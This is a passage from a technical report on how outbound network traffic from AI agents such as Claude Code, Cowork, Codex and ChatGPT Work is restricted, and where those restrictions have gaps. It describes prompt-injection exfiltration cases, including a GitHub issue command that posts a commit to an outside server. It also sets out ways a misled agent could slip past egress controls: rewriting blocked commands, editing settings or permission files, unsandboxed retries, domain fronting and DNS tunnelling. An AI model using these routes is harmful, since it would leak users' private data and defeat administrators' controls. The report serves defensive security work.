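As in a local session, the bank's code repository stays in its own network, but Anthropic receives the passages that the agent reads. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature, says that files and repositories "don't leave" the customer's perimeter, but that is true only of files the agent never reads.

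A "self-hosted" sandbox can run outside the customer's premises, because Anthropic supports sandboxes from hosting companies such as Cloudflare and Modal. The agent's commands then run in a third party's data centre, and the customer's office firewall doesn't apply unless someone routes the traffic through it.

The customer also takes over much of the security work. Anthropic's *Security model* warns that without limits on outbound traffic, a compromised tool could contact any outside server. Anthropic doesn't inspect the software in the sandbox, and it can't confirm that someone has stolen the worker's key. The key lets its holder collect work and submit results, so a thief might be able to feed the agent false output. If the customer revokes the key, the worker's next call fails.

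Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a related option that runs more of the agent on the customer's machines. These machines start a Claude Code process for each session, so the agent loop runs there as well. Employees can start sessions from the web or a phone, and the sessions can reach internal services. Anthropic still receives the prompts and tool results, and it stores the transcript so users can resume the session on another device.

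As of late 2026, this option is in public beta for Team and Enterprise customers. Anthropic recommends its own hosting for most enterprises, because customers who run their own machines need engineers to maintain them. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data can't use the beta, although they may be among the customers most interested in keeping code on their own machines.

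### Reaching a private server through a tunnel

If an agent needs only one internal database, the company can leave the agent's code in the vendor's cloud and connect it through a tunnel to an MCP server in front of the database. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a small program, `tunnel-client`, that runs in the company's network. It polls OpenAI for waiting requests, passes each one to the MCP server and sends back the response. If the program stops, requests fail until it reconnects, so an administrator can cut off the agent's access to the database by stopping the program.

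Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, explains why OpenAI built the tunnel. A public address would expose the server to everyone, another company's tunnel would add a supplier to review, and a VPN would usually open more of the network than one tool needs. OpenAI's tunnel reaches only the servers the customer has configured. It can also call internal web services that don't use MCP, but the agent has to choose from the customer's list and can't supply an address.

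Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their tunnels as outbound-only. According to Anthropic's *Architecture and components*, the term refers to the connection, not to the requests inside it. The customer's program opens the connection outward, and the agent's requests then travel inward over it, so a firewall that blocks every incoming connection will still let those requests through.

Anthropic's tunnel uses port 7844, so a firewall can block it separately from ordinary web traffic. OpenAI's uses port 443 and, by default, the same hostname as OpenAI's API. A firewall that allows the API by name would probably allow the tunnel too, and a proxy could distinguish them only by decrypting the traffic. Kurylenko counts it as an advantage that a developer can connect a server on a laptop without waiting for a firewall change, but this also means that an internal tool could become available to a cloud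 agent without any change to the network's rules. OpenAI lets organisations restrict tunnels by role, but it also supports tunnels for personal accounts, which an organisation's roles presumably wouldn't cover.

OpenAI relays the requests and responses through its own endpoint. Anthropic's tunnel, a research preview for Enterprise customers, passes through the network company Cloudflare. According to Anthropic, a second layer of encryption prevents Cloudflare from reading the messages, though Cloudflare still receives details such as the customer's outgoing IP address and the timing and volume of the traffic. Anthropic can read the messages because the encryption runs between its systems and the customer's proxy.

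Anthropic's tunnel doesn't sign in to the private MCP server, so the server needs its own access checks. Some internal tools have none because their owners assume that only people in the office can reach them. Once such a tool has a tunnel, anyone who can use the connector in Claude may be able to query it. The tunnel is also an exception to the rule that a cloud session can't reach the company's network. The sandbox still can't open a private address, but the agent can send requests to the MCP server.

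### Permissions for a single task

A tunnel or connected folder usually stays available after the task that needed it ends. *Nexus* (2026), by Nexilume Research, proposes a platform that grants access for one task at a time. In one of its examples, an agent processes files on a workstation, consults a hosted model to write a report, and submits the report through an app on the user's phone.

The user's request creates a record called a run, with an attached permission that names the user, the devices the agent may use and the operations it may perform on each. When the agent requests a file write, Nexus checks the permission before sending the command to the workstation, where a small program carries it out and returns the result. If the workstation can't accept incoming connections, it keeps an outbound connection open to a relay, much as the tunnels do.

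The researchers tested revoking a permission during a task. In six trials, they revoked it after the agent had made a permitted read, and Nexus blocked the write that followed. In matching trials with the permission left in place, the agent finished the task. Six trials by the system's own developers show that the mechanism can work, but not how reliable it would be in regular use. Revocation also can't retrieve what the agent has already read.

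Nexus separates the agent's reasoning from the device but sends the device's results back to the agent. If the agent runs in the cloud, the cloud receives the commands and their results. The cloud part of Nexus also stores the run's outputs and a record of its progress. The permission limits what the agent can do on the workstation, but anything the agent is allowed to read can end up on the cloud provider's servers.

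Splitting a task between machines can also cause work to be repeated after a failure. Suppose the workstation adds a line to a file, but the connection drops before the cloud records it. The cloud has no record of the addition, and if it repeats the command, the file may contain the line twice. When the researchers interrupted tasks in this system, the restarted tasks repeated six additions each. Keeping a journal of completed operations eliminated the repeats and added an average of 0.933 seconds to an uninterrupted task.

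If a failure occurs after an action but before its journal entry is written, the journal can't show that the action ran. Nexus then stops automatic retries unless the receiving service can recognise a repeated request. Investigators may therefore find that an action changed a file on the workstation even though the cloud's record doesn't show it as completed.

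## How outbound traffic from an agent is restricted

The thefts described so far ended with a request that carried private data to a place the attacker could read. An egress restriction is meant to block that request, even if the agent has already accepted a hidden instruction. The agent may try to get around the restriction, so how well it works depends largely on where it runs and whether the agent can change it.

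### Four places to put a restriction

Suppose a coding agent reads a malicious comment and then tries to send the company's source code to an unfamiliar website. Any of four controls could stop it: a rule in the agent's own application, a filter in the sandbox or virtual machine, a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, or the company's firewall. A compromised agent can tamper with the application rule most easily and the firewall least easily.

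An application checks its own rules before an action starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules work from the text of a command, and in one mode a second model also checks whether the command is safe. A misled agent can get around a rule by changing that text. If a rule blocks the download program `curl`, the agent can write a short script that opens the same connection. It may also be able to edit the settings file that contains the rule. Claude Code's sandbox normally prevents commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, but if a user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions, a command can edit those files to gain more access on the next run. The agent normally can't edit a policy file that only administrators can write to. Errico goes further and treats the whole layer that processes untrusted text as potentially compromised, and so rules it out as the security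 boundary.

A sandbox filter restricts the running program, however its command was written. On Linux, Claude Code starts each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. The only way out is through a proxy that Claude Code runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox. A malicious script that ignores the settings directing programs to the proxy has no connection.

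The agent can still run some commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry the command outside, sometimes without prompting the user. Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a downloaded project's settings could turn them back on. Users can also list programs that always run outside the sandbox. If the list includes Docker Compose, which starts containers from instructions in a file, the agent can rewrite that file and have Docker Compose run it with the user's full access.

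A mandatory proxy outside the sandbox is harder to tamper with. All traffic from the sandbox in a Cowork cloud session passes through one, and Anthropic says the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass it. Even a script that took full control of the sandbox couldn't add to the list of allowed destinations, but it could still send data to any destination already on it. The customer chooses the list but relies on Anthropic to run the proxy correctly.

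No program on a laptop can change the company's firewall, and the firewall also covers programs that run outside the sandbox. But it usually can't distinguish the agent from the employee's browser, so it has to permit every site that employees need. It also doesn't cover cloud sessions or laptops used at home. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* describes the firewall and the agent's own allowlist as independent boundaries, with the allowlist being stricter. A company that wants to restrict local agents therefore needs both a narrow allowlist near the agent and a firewall that blocks traffic bypassing that list.

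### What happens to a permitted request

Suppose the sandbox allows connections to `registry.npmjs.org`, the server where JavaScript programmers download code packages. The agent runs a command to install a package that formats dates.

The installer reads the proxy's address from an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, and asks the proxy to connect to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443. A program that ignores this variable can't connect, even to a permitted site. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user's tests couldn't reach an outside service, and another user replied that the JavaScript requests had to use the proxy variable. This kind of failure can look like a missing allowlist entry, but permitting more sites would weaken the restriction without fixing the problem.

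The proxy compares the hostname with its rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex's local proxy, `*.example.com` permits `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` permits both. A rule that denies a host overrides one that allows it. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number permits every port on that host.

Claude Code then looks up the permitted name, and its proxy refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the computer itself or to certain other local addresses, including the cloud metadata address. The proxy allows a permitted intranet name to resolve to a private address. Codex's proxy blocks this unless the user makes an exception.

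An attacker who controls a permitted name's DNS records may be able to defeat this check through DNS rebinding. The attacker's DNS server returns a harmless public address for the check, then an internal address when the proxy makes the connection. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because eliminating it would require the proxy to keep using the exact address it had checked. For users who face hostile DNS servers, OpenAI recommends adding a restriction at a lower network layer. Claude Code skips its own address check when it sends traffic through a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy does the lookup.

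Once the connection is open, the installer and the registry set up encryption. The installer normally starts by sending the site's name unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a server hosting many sites can select the right one. The rest of the request is encrypted, but a firewall can read this field, and Anthropic recommends using it to allow Claude Desktop's traffic.

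Some policies also check the request's method, which states the kind of operation, such as GET to retrieve data or POST to submit it. Because the method is encrypted, a proxy must decrypt the request to check it. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, although an experimental setting allows it.

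Finally, the proxy can log requests. Docker's *Policies* describes a command that lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted, including blocked attempts. According to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), when the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to its pull request (its proposed set of code changes). A programmer is likely to read the warning there. Claude Code includes the blocked host's name in the command's result. This helps the agent explain the failure, but an agent that has been misled could use the name to choose another destination.

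When traffic stays encrypted, a log can record the hostname, IP address, port, time and amount of data in each direction, but not which package the agent requested, which account it used or what it sent. An investigator might notice a 40-megabyte upload to a code host at 3 a.m. but could miss a stolen password, which would add only a few bytes to an ordinary request.

### Codex cloud's internet setting

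Codex cloud runs programming tasks on OpenAI's servers in two phases. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access so they can install what the project needs. The agent runs second, by default without internet access. The setup scripts can use the environment's stored secrets, such as access keys, but OpenAI removes these before the agent starts.

This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but not from a malicious package that runs during setup, when both the secrets and an open internet connection are available. A team can reduce the risk by pinning package versions and giving the setup phase only the secrets it needs.

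OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how customers can turn on internet access for the agent phase separately for each environment, the saved configuration in which tasks run. They can start with an empty allowlist, use a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow all domains. They can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for retrieving information rather than submitting it.

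In an example attack from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub. The description includes a command that supposedly causes an error, with a request to run it and report the output. The command sends the project's latest commit (saved change) to an outside server with a POST request. OpenAI describes the leaked data as the commit message, but the command uses `git show HEAD`, which normally prints the changed lines of code as well.

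Codex's preset domain list and its method limit would each block this command, because the outside server isn't on the list and the method limit doesn't allow POST. The domain list gives stronger protection, since an attacker could get past the method limit by rewriting the command to put a short secret in the address of a GET request. If the customer had permitted all domains, neither limit would stop that request.

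Willison counted 71 entries in the preset list when OpenAI introduced the setting in June 2025, and the list in OpenAI's documentation also has 71. Most are for package registries and programming languages, but the list also includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. An entry appears to cover its subdomains, since Python packages download from `files.pythonhosted.org` and the list has only `pythonhosted.org`. If so, the `google.com` entry covers many services unrelated to installing software. A project that needs only Python packages can start with the empty list and add the few hosts it uses.

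### ChatGPT's closed container and open computer

In January 2026, OpenAI let code in ordinary ChatGPT conversations install public packages without giving it general internet access. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that environment variables pointed the package installers to a server inside OpenAI's network, which supplied packages from the public registries. Another variable gave the container's network policy as `caas_packages_only`.

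The installers signed in to this server under the username "reader", which suggests that they could download packages but not publish them. If so, the code had no obvious way to upload a stolen file through the server. A direct connection to a public registry would have been less safe, because anyone with an account can upload there.

ChatGPT could also save a file from the public web into the container with the separate download tool. When Willison asked it to build a new address containing extra data and download from there, the tool blocked the request because ChatGPT hadn't already viewed that address. A different web tool blocked a long address containing the earlier prompts but accepted a shorter one that ChatGPT had composed, and even a short address can hold a six-digit security code. Willison thought the design was probably safe, though he wondered whether it would withstand an attack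 by an experienced security researcher.

The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Willison found in August that ChatGPT Work had unrestricted internet access, and that OpenAI hadn't explained how the product defends against prompt injection. The documentation was so sparse that he asked the agent to list its 223 tools. In his own post, Willison (2026) called ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing".

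Some limits apply to ChatGPT Work's browser. Shlok found a permission record that specifies which sites the agent may act on and whether it may move files to or from them. OpenAI copies this record onto the agent's computer. It's unclear from Shlok's account whether the browser service relies on that copy or checks its own. If it relies on the copy on the agent's computer, a misled agent might be able to edit the file and grant itself access. Otherwise, editing the file would have no effect. In either case, browser permissions wouldn't restrict a command that connects to the internet directly.

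Other vendors' cloud agents have different defaults. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives its cloud agents internet access by default and runs their terminal commands without approval, though customers can restrict the domains. By default, GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, which repository administrators can change or turn off. For its agentic workflows, a separate product, GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes ready-made lists for particular programming ecosystems, so a Python project doesn't need to permit the JavaScript registry. A cloud agent may therefore have unrestricted network access even if it runs in a sandbox.

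### How Claude Desktop finds the corporate proxy

Many companies use a PAC (proxy auto-configuration) script to direct their computers to a proxy. For each destination, the script specifies either a proxy or a direct connection. Different parts of Claude Desktop may apply the same script differently.

The table below describes the version for organisations that get the model through another company's service or their own gateway, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026.

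| Component | Traffic it sends | How it finds the proxy | When it can connect directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app window | Sign-in, web fetches in Chat and Cowork, managed remote MCP servers | Applies the computer's proxy settings to each request | When the settings call for a direct connection |
| The agent | Model requests and, in Code sessions, web fetches | Receives one proxy from the app, based on the model's address | When the settings send model traffic directly or offer only a SOCKS proxy, a type it can't use |
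| Cowork's sandboxed shell | Commands that the agent runs in Cowork | Uses its own copy of the script on macOS and Windows, and no proxy settings on Linux | On Linux, and elsewhere if it can't get a copy of the script |

Suppose a bank reaches the model through a gateway in its own network. Its PAC script sends internal traffic directly and everything else through a proxy. When an employee starts a Code session, the app looks up the proxy setting for the gateway. Because the gateway is internal, the agent normally starts without a proxy. If it then fetches a public web page, the request bypasses the bank's proxy, even though the employee's browser would use the proxy for the same page. If the firewall permits direct connections, the fetch succeeds and the employee has no reason to notice the bypass.

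On macOS, the sandboxed shell can't download the proxy script from most unencrypted web addresses, so shell commands may connect directly even though the app and agent still follow the script. A script that chooses a proxy by the computer's network address can also give the shell the wrong result, because it receives the sandbox's internal address instead of the laptop's.

On macOS and Windows, an administrator can remove these differences by setting one fixed proxy for all three components. If that proxy is unavailable, requests fail. The administrator can instead specify a fixed PAC script, but if the components can't download it, they connect directly. The fixed proxy is safer for a company that would rather interrupt work than let traffic go uninspected. On Linux, the shell ignores both settings.

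Anthropic warns that a proxy setting is "routing, not enforcement", because a program can ignore it and connect directly if the network allows. A company's firewall therefore has to block direct connections and allow only traffic that goes through the proxy. Older instructions can overstate what the setting covers. In July 2026, *Telemetry and egress* told administrators that the sandbox followed the computer's proxy settings without extra configuration, but didn't mention that Linux was an exception.

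### Why a permitted destination can still receive stolen data

An allowlist usually specifies websites, but many websites hold data for millions of separate accounts. In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic's permitted API using the attacker's key. Similarly, if a company permits GitHub so that an agent can save code in the company's repository, the agent may also be able to send the code to an attacker's repository.

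Anthropic warned in October 2025 that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` could let data be exfiltrated. Docker gives a similar warning about sites where users publish their own content. Neither company's hostname filter inspects what the agent sends, so the user has to decide whether every service at an allowed hostname is an acceptable destination.

A proxy that decrypts traffic could apply stricter rules, such as permitting only the company's own area of the code host or rejecting an access key that belongs to another organisation. But the proxy then handles passwords, source code and other private data in readable form, so an attacker who takes control of it can obtain them.

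Claude Code has a related feature that protects the user's own credentials. It gives a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real access key, and its decrypting proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A malicious script therefore can't read the key and send it elsewhere. If the user doesn't choose any hosts, the proxy makes the replacement in requests to every permitted domain. The feature doesn't stop an attacker from uploading data with their own key.

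Domain fronting can hide a connection's real destination from a hostname filter. The program names a permitted site in the visible part of the connection and a different site inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting network, and that network accepts the mismatch, it may deliver the request to the second site. Anthropic and Docker both acknowledge that this may get past their filters. A proxy that decrypts the request can compare the two names.

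An agent can also leak data through a DNS lookup. Suppose it looks up a domain name that begins with encoded private data and ends with a domain the attacker controls. The company's DNS service forwards the query to the attacker's DNS server, which records it. This doesn't require connecting to a website, so a web proxy can't block it.

A full domain name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry data in a 32-symbol alphabet, each lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The 30,000-character contract from the earlier example would take 240 lookups. Claude Code's sandbox avoids this problem for ordinary commands because its proxy does the lookups, and only after the name has passed the allowlist. If a container can reach the company's DNS service directly, an administrator has to restrict its lookups as well as its web traffic.

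### What national cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that an attacker could put malicious instructions in an email that cause an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced this joint guidance on May 1, 2026, with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

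The guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its examples include system resets, deletion of critical records and outbound network traffic. Requiring approval for each new destination is practical, but requiring it for every request would be hard to sustain with a coding agent, which may download hundreds of files in a few minutes. People also tend to approve frequent prompts, as Claude Code's users did. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts so that users saw one action while the agent carried out another.

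A company could apply the advice by having a person approve the allowlist and any later additions, while the proxy enforces the list on each request. Sending a confidential file to a permitted service might still need separate approval. This is only one interpretation of the guidance, but it reserves people's attention for decisions they can reasonably check.

In further advice published on July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations start with well-defined, lower-risk tasks, give agents only the permissions they need, require approval for sensitive actions and monitor agents continuously. A coding agent that works on one project with two outside services is easier to restrict than an office assistant that might need to access any website.

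### A policy for one package registry and one code host

Suppose a team uses Claude Code on Linux laptops for a JavaScript project. The agent has to download packages from npm, and download and save code on GitHub. As of late 2026, an administrator could set the following policy through device management:

1. Turn on the sandbox and `failIfUnavailable`, and set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Claude Code then won't start without the sandbox, and the agent can't retry a blocked command outside it.
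2. Permit only `registry.npmjs.org:443` and `github.com:443`, and turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. Otherwise, a programmer who permanently allows the web-fetching tool to read a site also opens that site to shell commands.
3. Use encrypted web connections for GitHub. Git can also connect through SSH, but ordinary SSH ignores the sandbox's proxy settings and would fail.
4. Give the agent a GitHub key that works only for this project. If the team uses placeholders for the key, it should test that the agent can still save code to GitHub.
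5. Block sandboxed commands from reading folders that contain passwords and keys, since by default they can read most of the computer.
6. Restrict the web-fetching tool and MCP servers separately, because the sandbox's allowlist doesn't cover them. For general documentation, the team could use cached retrieval instead of permitting more websites.
7. Configure the company's firewall to block direct connections from the laptops, and its proxy to permit only the services that the laptops need.

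The agent loop runs outside this sandbox, so the company's proxy must also let it contact the model. If the team instead runs all of Claude Code inside a container, the container's allowlist must also include the hosts that Anthropic lists for model requests and sign-in. Shell commands, which can't reach Anthropic's API from the narrower sandbox, could then reach it from the container, opening the kind of upload route that PromptArmor used.

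A rule that permits only GET requests would work for most package downloads, but it would be unsuitable here because Git normally uses POST both to download code from GitHub and to save changes there. If the company's proxy supports separate rules for each site, the administrator could apply the GET-only rule to the registry alone.

The policy would block the attack in OpenAI's example, because the outside server isn't on the list. The following risks would remain:

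- The agent could send source code to an attacker's GitHub account with a key supplied by the attacker. It could also put private data in a comment on the company's own project, if outsiders can read that project.
- The agent could publish stolen files to npm as a package under the attacker's account. An internal copy of the registry that accepts only downloads would prevent this, much as OpenAI's package server appeared to do.
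- A malicious package could run code during installation. That code could damage the project or send any file it can read to either permitted site.
- Package requests could reveal private information. If the agent asks the public registry for an internal package, the registry receives the package's name.
- Anthropic would still receive whatever the agent reads.
- A hidden instruction could persuade the agent to ask the programmer for help. Commands that the programmer types in another terminal run outside the sandbox, with the programmer's full access.

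## What administrators expect a setting to cover, and what it covers

The policy for npm and GitHub needed seven steps because no single Claude Code setting restricts every way the agent can reach the internet. Most settings in an administrator's console cover only some of a product's execution paths, but they often have broader names, such as "network access" or "IP allowlist", which make it easy to assume that they cover the whole product.

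The table below compares seven settings, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. The information is from late 2026, except for the row on Codex's managed requirements, which is from June. "Covered" means that the setting can limit or stop what the agent does on that path. "Undocumented" means that the vendor's page about the setting doesn't mention the path, so an administrator can't assume that the path is covered or that it isn't.

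| Setting | Agent's work on the device | Cloud session | Provider-side web search | Remote connectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop's egress list, where another company supplies the model | Covered in Cowork, partly covered in Code | Undocumented | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cowork's network-access setting, where Anthropic supplies the model | Commands covered; Anthropic's pages conflict on web fetches | Commands covered, web fetches not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
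| Claude's device-management keys for local MCP servers and extensions | Those servers and extensions covered | Not covered, except for requests that go through the desktop app | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Network access not covered in Codex; undocumented in Work | Network access not covered in Codex; undocumented in Work | Covered in ChatGPT | Depends on the workspace's app settings |
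| ChatGPT's IP allowlist | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Work Cloud permission, turned off | Not covered | Covered in Work, not covered in Codex | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Codex's managed requirements | Covered | Undocumented | Covered by a separate key | MCP servers covered by a separate list |

### An empty egress list doesn't take Claude offline

Suppose a hospital uses Claude Desktop with a model accessed through Google Cloud. The administrator empties the app's egress list, `coworkEgressAllowedHosts`, to take its agent, Cowork, offline. When an employee then asks about a newly approved drug, Cowork can't fetch web pages and its shell commands can't reach the internet, but it can still search the web. Anthropic says the egress list doesn't apply to web search because the search runs at the provider. To turn it off, the administrator has to add `WebSearch`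 to a separate list of disabled tools.

Provider-side search is less useful for stealing data than an open internet connection, because queries go to the provider rather than to a server the attacker chooses. But the egress list doesn't cover search or connectors, so even when the list is empty, an attacker may be able to get instructions in through search results and data out through a connector.

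The list has other exceptions. A plugin can add a command-line tool to Cowork's sandbox and declare the hosts the tool needs, and the tool can then reach those hosts whatever the list contains. If the hospital routes page fetches through its own MCP server, the list doesn't apply to those fetches, and the server controls which sites to open.

In the same app's Code tab, each entry in the list only gives Claude Code advance permission to fetch from that host. The list doesn't block fetches from other hosts, and in Auto mode, the default for new Code sessions, Claude Code fetches from them without asking the user. An administrator who lists three hosts has therefore limited Cowork's fetches to those three but hasn't limited Code's. The list does restrict Code's shell commands where Claude Code's sandbox is running. On Windows, which has no such sandbox, the commands can reach any host that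 the company's network allows.

Leaving the list unset can also have a different effect from emptying it. In Cowork and Chat, an unset list and an empty list both block every ordinary fetch. In Code, the effect of an unset list depends on how the configuration reached the laptop. If the configuration came through device management or another managed source, Claude Desktop turns on the sandbox and shell commands can't reach any host. If an administrator's script copied a configuration file to the laptop, an unset list normally leaves shell commands unrestricted, even if the laptop is enrolled in device management. An empty list in that file turns on the sandbox where the computer supports it, but the employee can edit the file to turn the sandbox off.

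### How Cowork changed under the same setting

Organisations that use Anthropic's own service have a different network setting, and Anthropic's description of it changed during 2026. In March, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed only web search as an exception. By October, *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* also listed web fetches and MCP servers, including Claude in Chrome.

| Date | Where Cowork ran | Documented exceptions to the network setting | Central records of activity |
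|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The user's device | Web search | OpenTelemetry events, but no audit logs or Compliance API |
| October 2026 | The user's device or Anthropic's servers | Web search, web fetches, MCP servers and Claude in Chrome | OpenTelemetry events and the Compliance API |

Some of the exceptions on the longer list may have existed in March without being documented, so the list doesn't prove that the setting became weaker. But web fetches probably did move. In June, Anthropic described them as running on the user's device, subject to the organisation's network setting. According to the October page, they ran on Anthropic's servers and could open only search results and addresses the user had shared.

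Anthropic's current pages conflict on whether the organisation's network setting restricts web fetches in local sessions. The architecture overview still says that a local session fetches pages from the device under that setting. The page for Team and Enterprise plans says that fetches run on the server and that the setting doesn't apply to them. The second statement may be meant only for cloud sessions, but the page doesn't say so. Until Anthropic resolves this, an administrator shouldn't rely on the network setting to restrict web fetches in either kind of session.

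Even in June, Anthropic's documentation didn't describe every customer's version of Cowork. Organisations that had started using it during its research preview were still on an older design, and Anthropic planned to email them before moving them to the new one.

After the move to the cloud, an earlier approval could also cover uses that the approver hadn't considered. Suppose the owner of a small company on the Team plan approved Cowork in March, partly because it stored conversation history on employees' computers. By October, Team plans allowed cloud sessions by default, and those sessions save conversations and files to the member's Claude account. Unless the owner turned the new option off, employees could run cloud sessions under the March approval.

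An administrator who rejected Cowork in March might now have reason to reconsider. Anthropic had warned organisations that needed audit trails not to use it for regulated work, but the Compliance API now captures cloud sessions. Enterprise administrators can also use the API to retrieve conversations from local sessions, though they still can't delete those conversations centrally.

### Different plans and different switches

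The architecture overview says that Cowork sessions run in the cloud "by default", but on Enterprise plans, cloud sessions are off until an owner turns them on and grants the capability to a group. Organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, can't use cloud sessions.

On Enterprise plans, most new tasks start in a mode where employees approve actions manually. Tasks in Cowork's side panel in Chrome, however, start in automatic mode unless the organisation changes the default. An administrator who tests only the desktop app could therefore wrongly assume that tasks in the side panel also start with manual approval.

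No single setting controls all of Claude's browsing. The setting for the built-in browser also covers the browser in Claude Code. In the latest version of the desktop app, turning it off limits the Claude Code browser to local development servers. According to Anthropic, the built-in browser setting doesn't affect Claude in Chrome, which has its own setting. A company that wants to keep Claude out of its employees' signed-in accounts has to check both. Anthropic moved the built-in browser setting to a different menu between October and the latest version of the page, so internal instructions written before the move may now point to the wrong menu.

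The device-management keys in the table turn off local MCP servers and desktop extensions. They apply to the Claude app on a managed laptop, so they also restrict what a cloud session can do through that app, but they don't apply to the sandbox on Anthropic's servers. If a cloud session reads a spreadsheet from the laptop and then processes it with a script in the sandbox, the keys can affect access to the spreadsheet but not the script. The owner has to restrict the script's network access in the organisation's Claude settings.

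A change to the network setting doesn't affect a Cowork session that has already started. If an administrator removes a domain from the allowlist during a suspected theft, an agent that is already running can still use that domain. The administrator also needs to stop the session.

In local sessions, security software on the laptop can't inspect Cowork's virtual machine from outside, but Anthropic now lets administrators run their own endpoint sensor inside it. The sensor reports to their company's usual security console. As of late 2026, this option is in beta on macOS and Windows and doesn't cover cloud sessions.

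### Lockdown Mode doesn't follow the user into Codex

The ChatGPT desktop app has a menu for switching between ChatGPT and Codex. Suppose an executive who uses Lockdown Mode reads confidential papers in ChatGPT, then switches to Codex to analyse a folder of sales data. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so Lockdown Mode's network restrictions don't apply after the switch.

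By default, Codex's local commands still have no network access, and its search tool uses cached pages. But these protections come from Codex's own settings, which the executive may be able to loosen unless an administrator has set Codex requirements. Turning on Lockdown Mode doesn't set those requirements.

Lockdown Mode's effect on ChatGPT Work is less clear. OpenAI's list of disabled features includes agent mode, an older feature, but not Work. The general limit on live browsing might apply to Work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it covers Work's cloud browser or the internet connection that Work's code uses. For employees who need Lockdown Mode's protection, the cautious choice is to turn Work off until OpenAI confirms what the mode covers.

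Lockdown Mode's coverage also depends on how ChatGPT reaches company documents. Searching a synchronised index can reduce outbound requests, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* announced in October 2026 that the connectors that synchronised documents under an administrator's control had been retired. OpenAI directed customers to apps that access Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time. A company that switched from a retired connector to one of these apps would now send live requests to those services, and would need to review the app's permissions even if its Lockdown Mode policy hadn't changed.

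### Turning off Work Cloud leaves Codex Cloud available

OpenAI has separate permissions for running Work in the cloud, Work on the device, Codex in the cloud and Codex on the device. Suppose a law firm turns off Work Cloud because its clients don't allow it to process their documents on a vendor's computers. According to OpenAI, this doesn't change access to Codex Cloud, so employees who have it can still run tasks on OpenAI's computers. They could give it a client's document, even though Codex is meant for software development.

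The firm would need to turn off both cloud permissions and check for an older version of Codex Cloud. In workspaces that used the older version, Code Review, Security Review and existing integrations with GitHub and the project-tracking service Linear still run on it. OpenAI's permissions page doesn't say whether turning off access to the new version also stops these uses of the older one.

OpenAI turns Work on by default for members with the standard role in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. It warns that access to local and cloud Work may change at different times during the rollout, so an administrator who checks an employee's account only once might miss a permission that appears later.

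### An IP allowlist can control who connects, not where an agent goes

The "IP allowlist" in a ChatGPT workspace lists the network addresses from which employees may use the workspace. An administrator could easily mistake it for a list of sites that agents may visit. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* explains that the setting is off by default and applies to users' traffic into ChatGPT, not to OpenAI's internal systems.

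Suppose a company allows connections to ChatGPT only from its office IP address. An employee at the office asks ChatGPT Work to run a cloud task researching a competitor. The request passes the check, and the agent can then open websites that aren't on the company's list. If the employee later tries to follow the task from home, they can sign in, but ChatGPT won't load new data. The task presumably continues, since it runs on OpenAI's computers and the rule applies only to the employee's connection.

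The allowlist is still useful because it can prevent someone on another network from using an employee's stolen password to read workspace data. It doesn't prevent a misled agent from sending that data to a website.

Companies can also misjudge which incoming connections the list covers. ChatGPT workspaces have separate lists for employees and for programs that collect records through the Compliance API, and OpenAI's developer API has its own. OpenAI says the developer list blocks API requests from unlisted addresses, even when they use a valid key, but doesn't restrict sign-in to the developer website. A company that uses ChatGPT and also calls the API from its own software therefore has to configure more than one list to protect both.

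OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its outgoing traffic comes from so that customers can recognise connections from its services. According to OpenAI, connectors and Codex cloud have separate published ranges, so a firewall rule written for one may not admit the other. Adding these ranges to the workspace's IP allowlist wouldn't restrict the agent.

### The missing controls in ChatGPT Atlas

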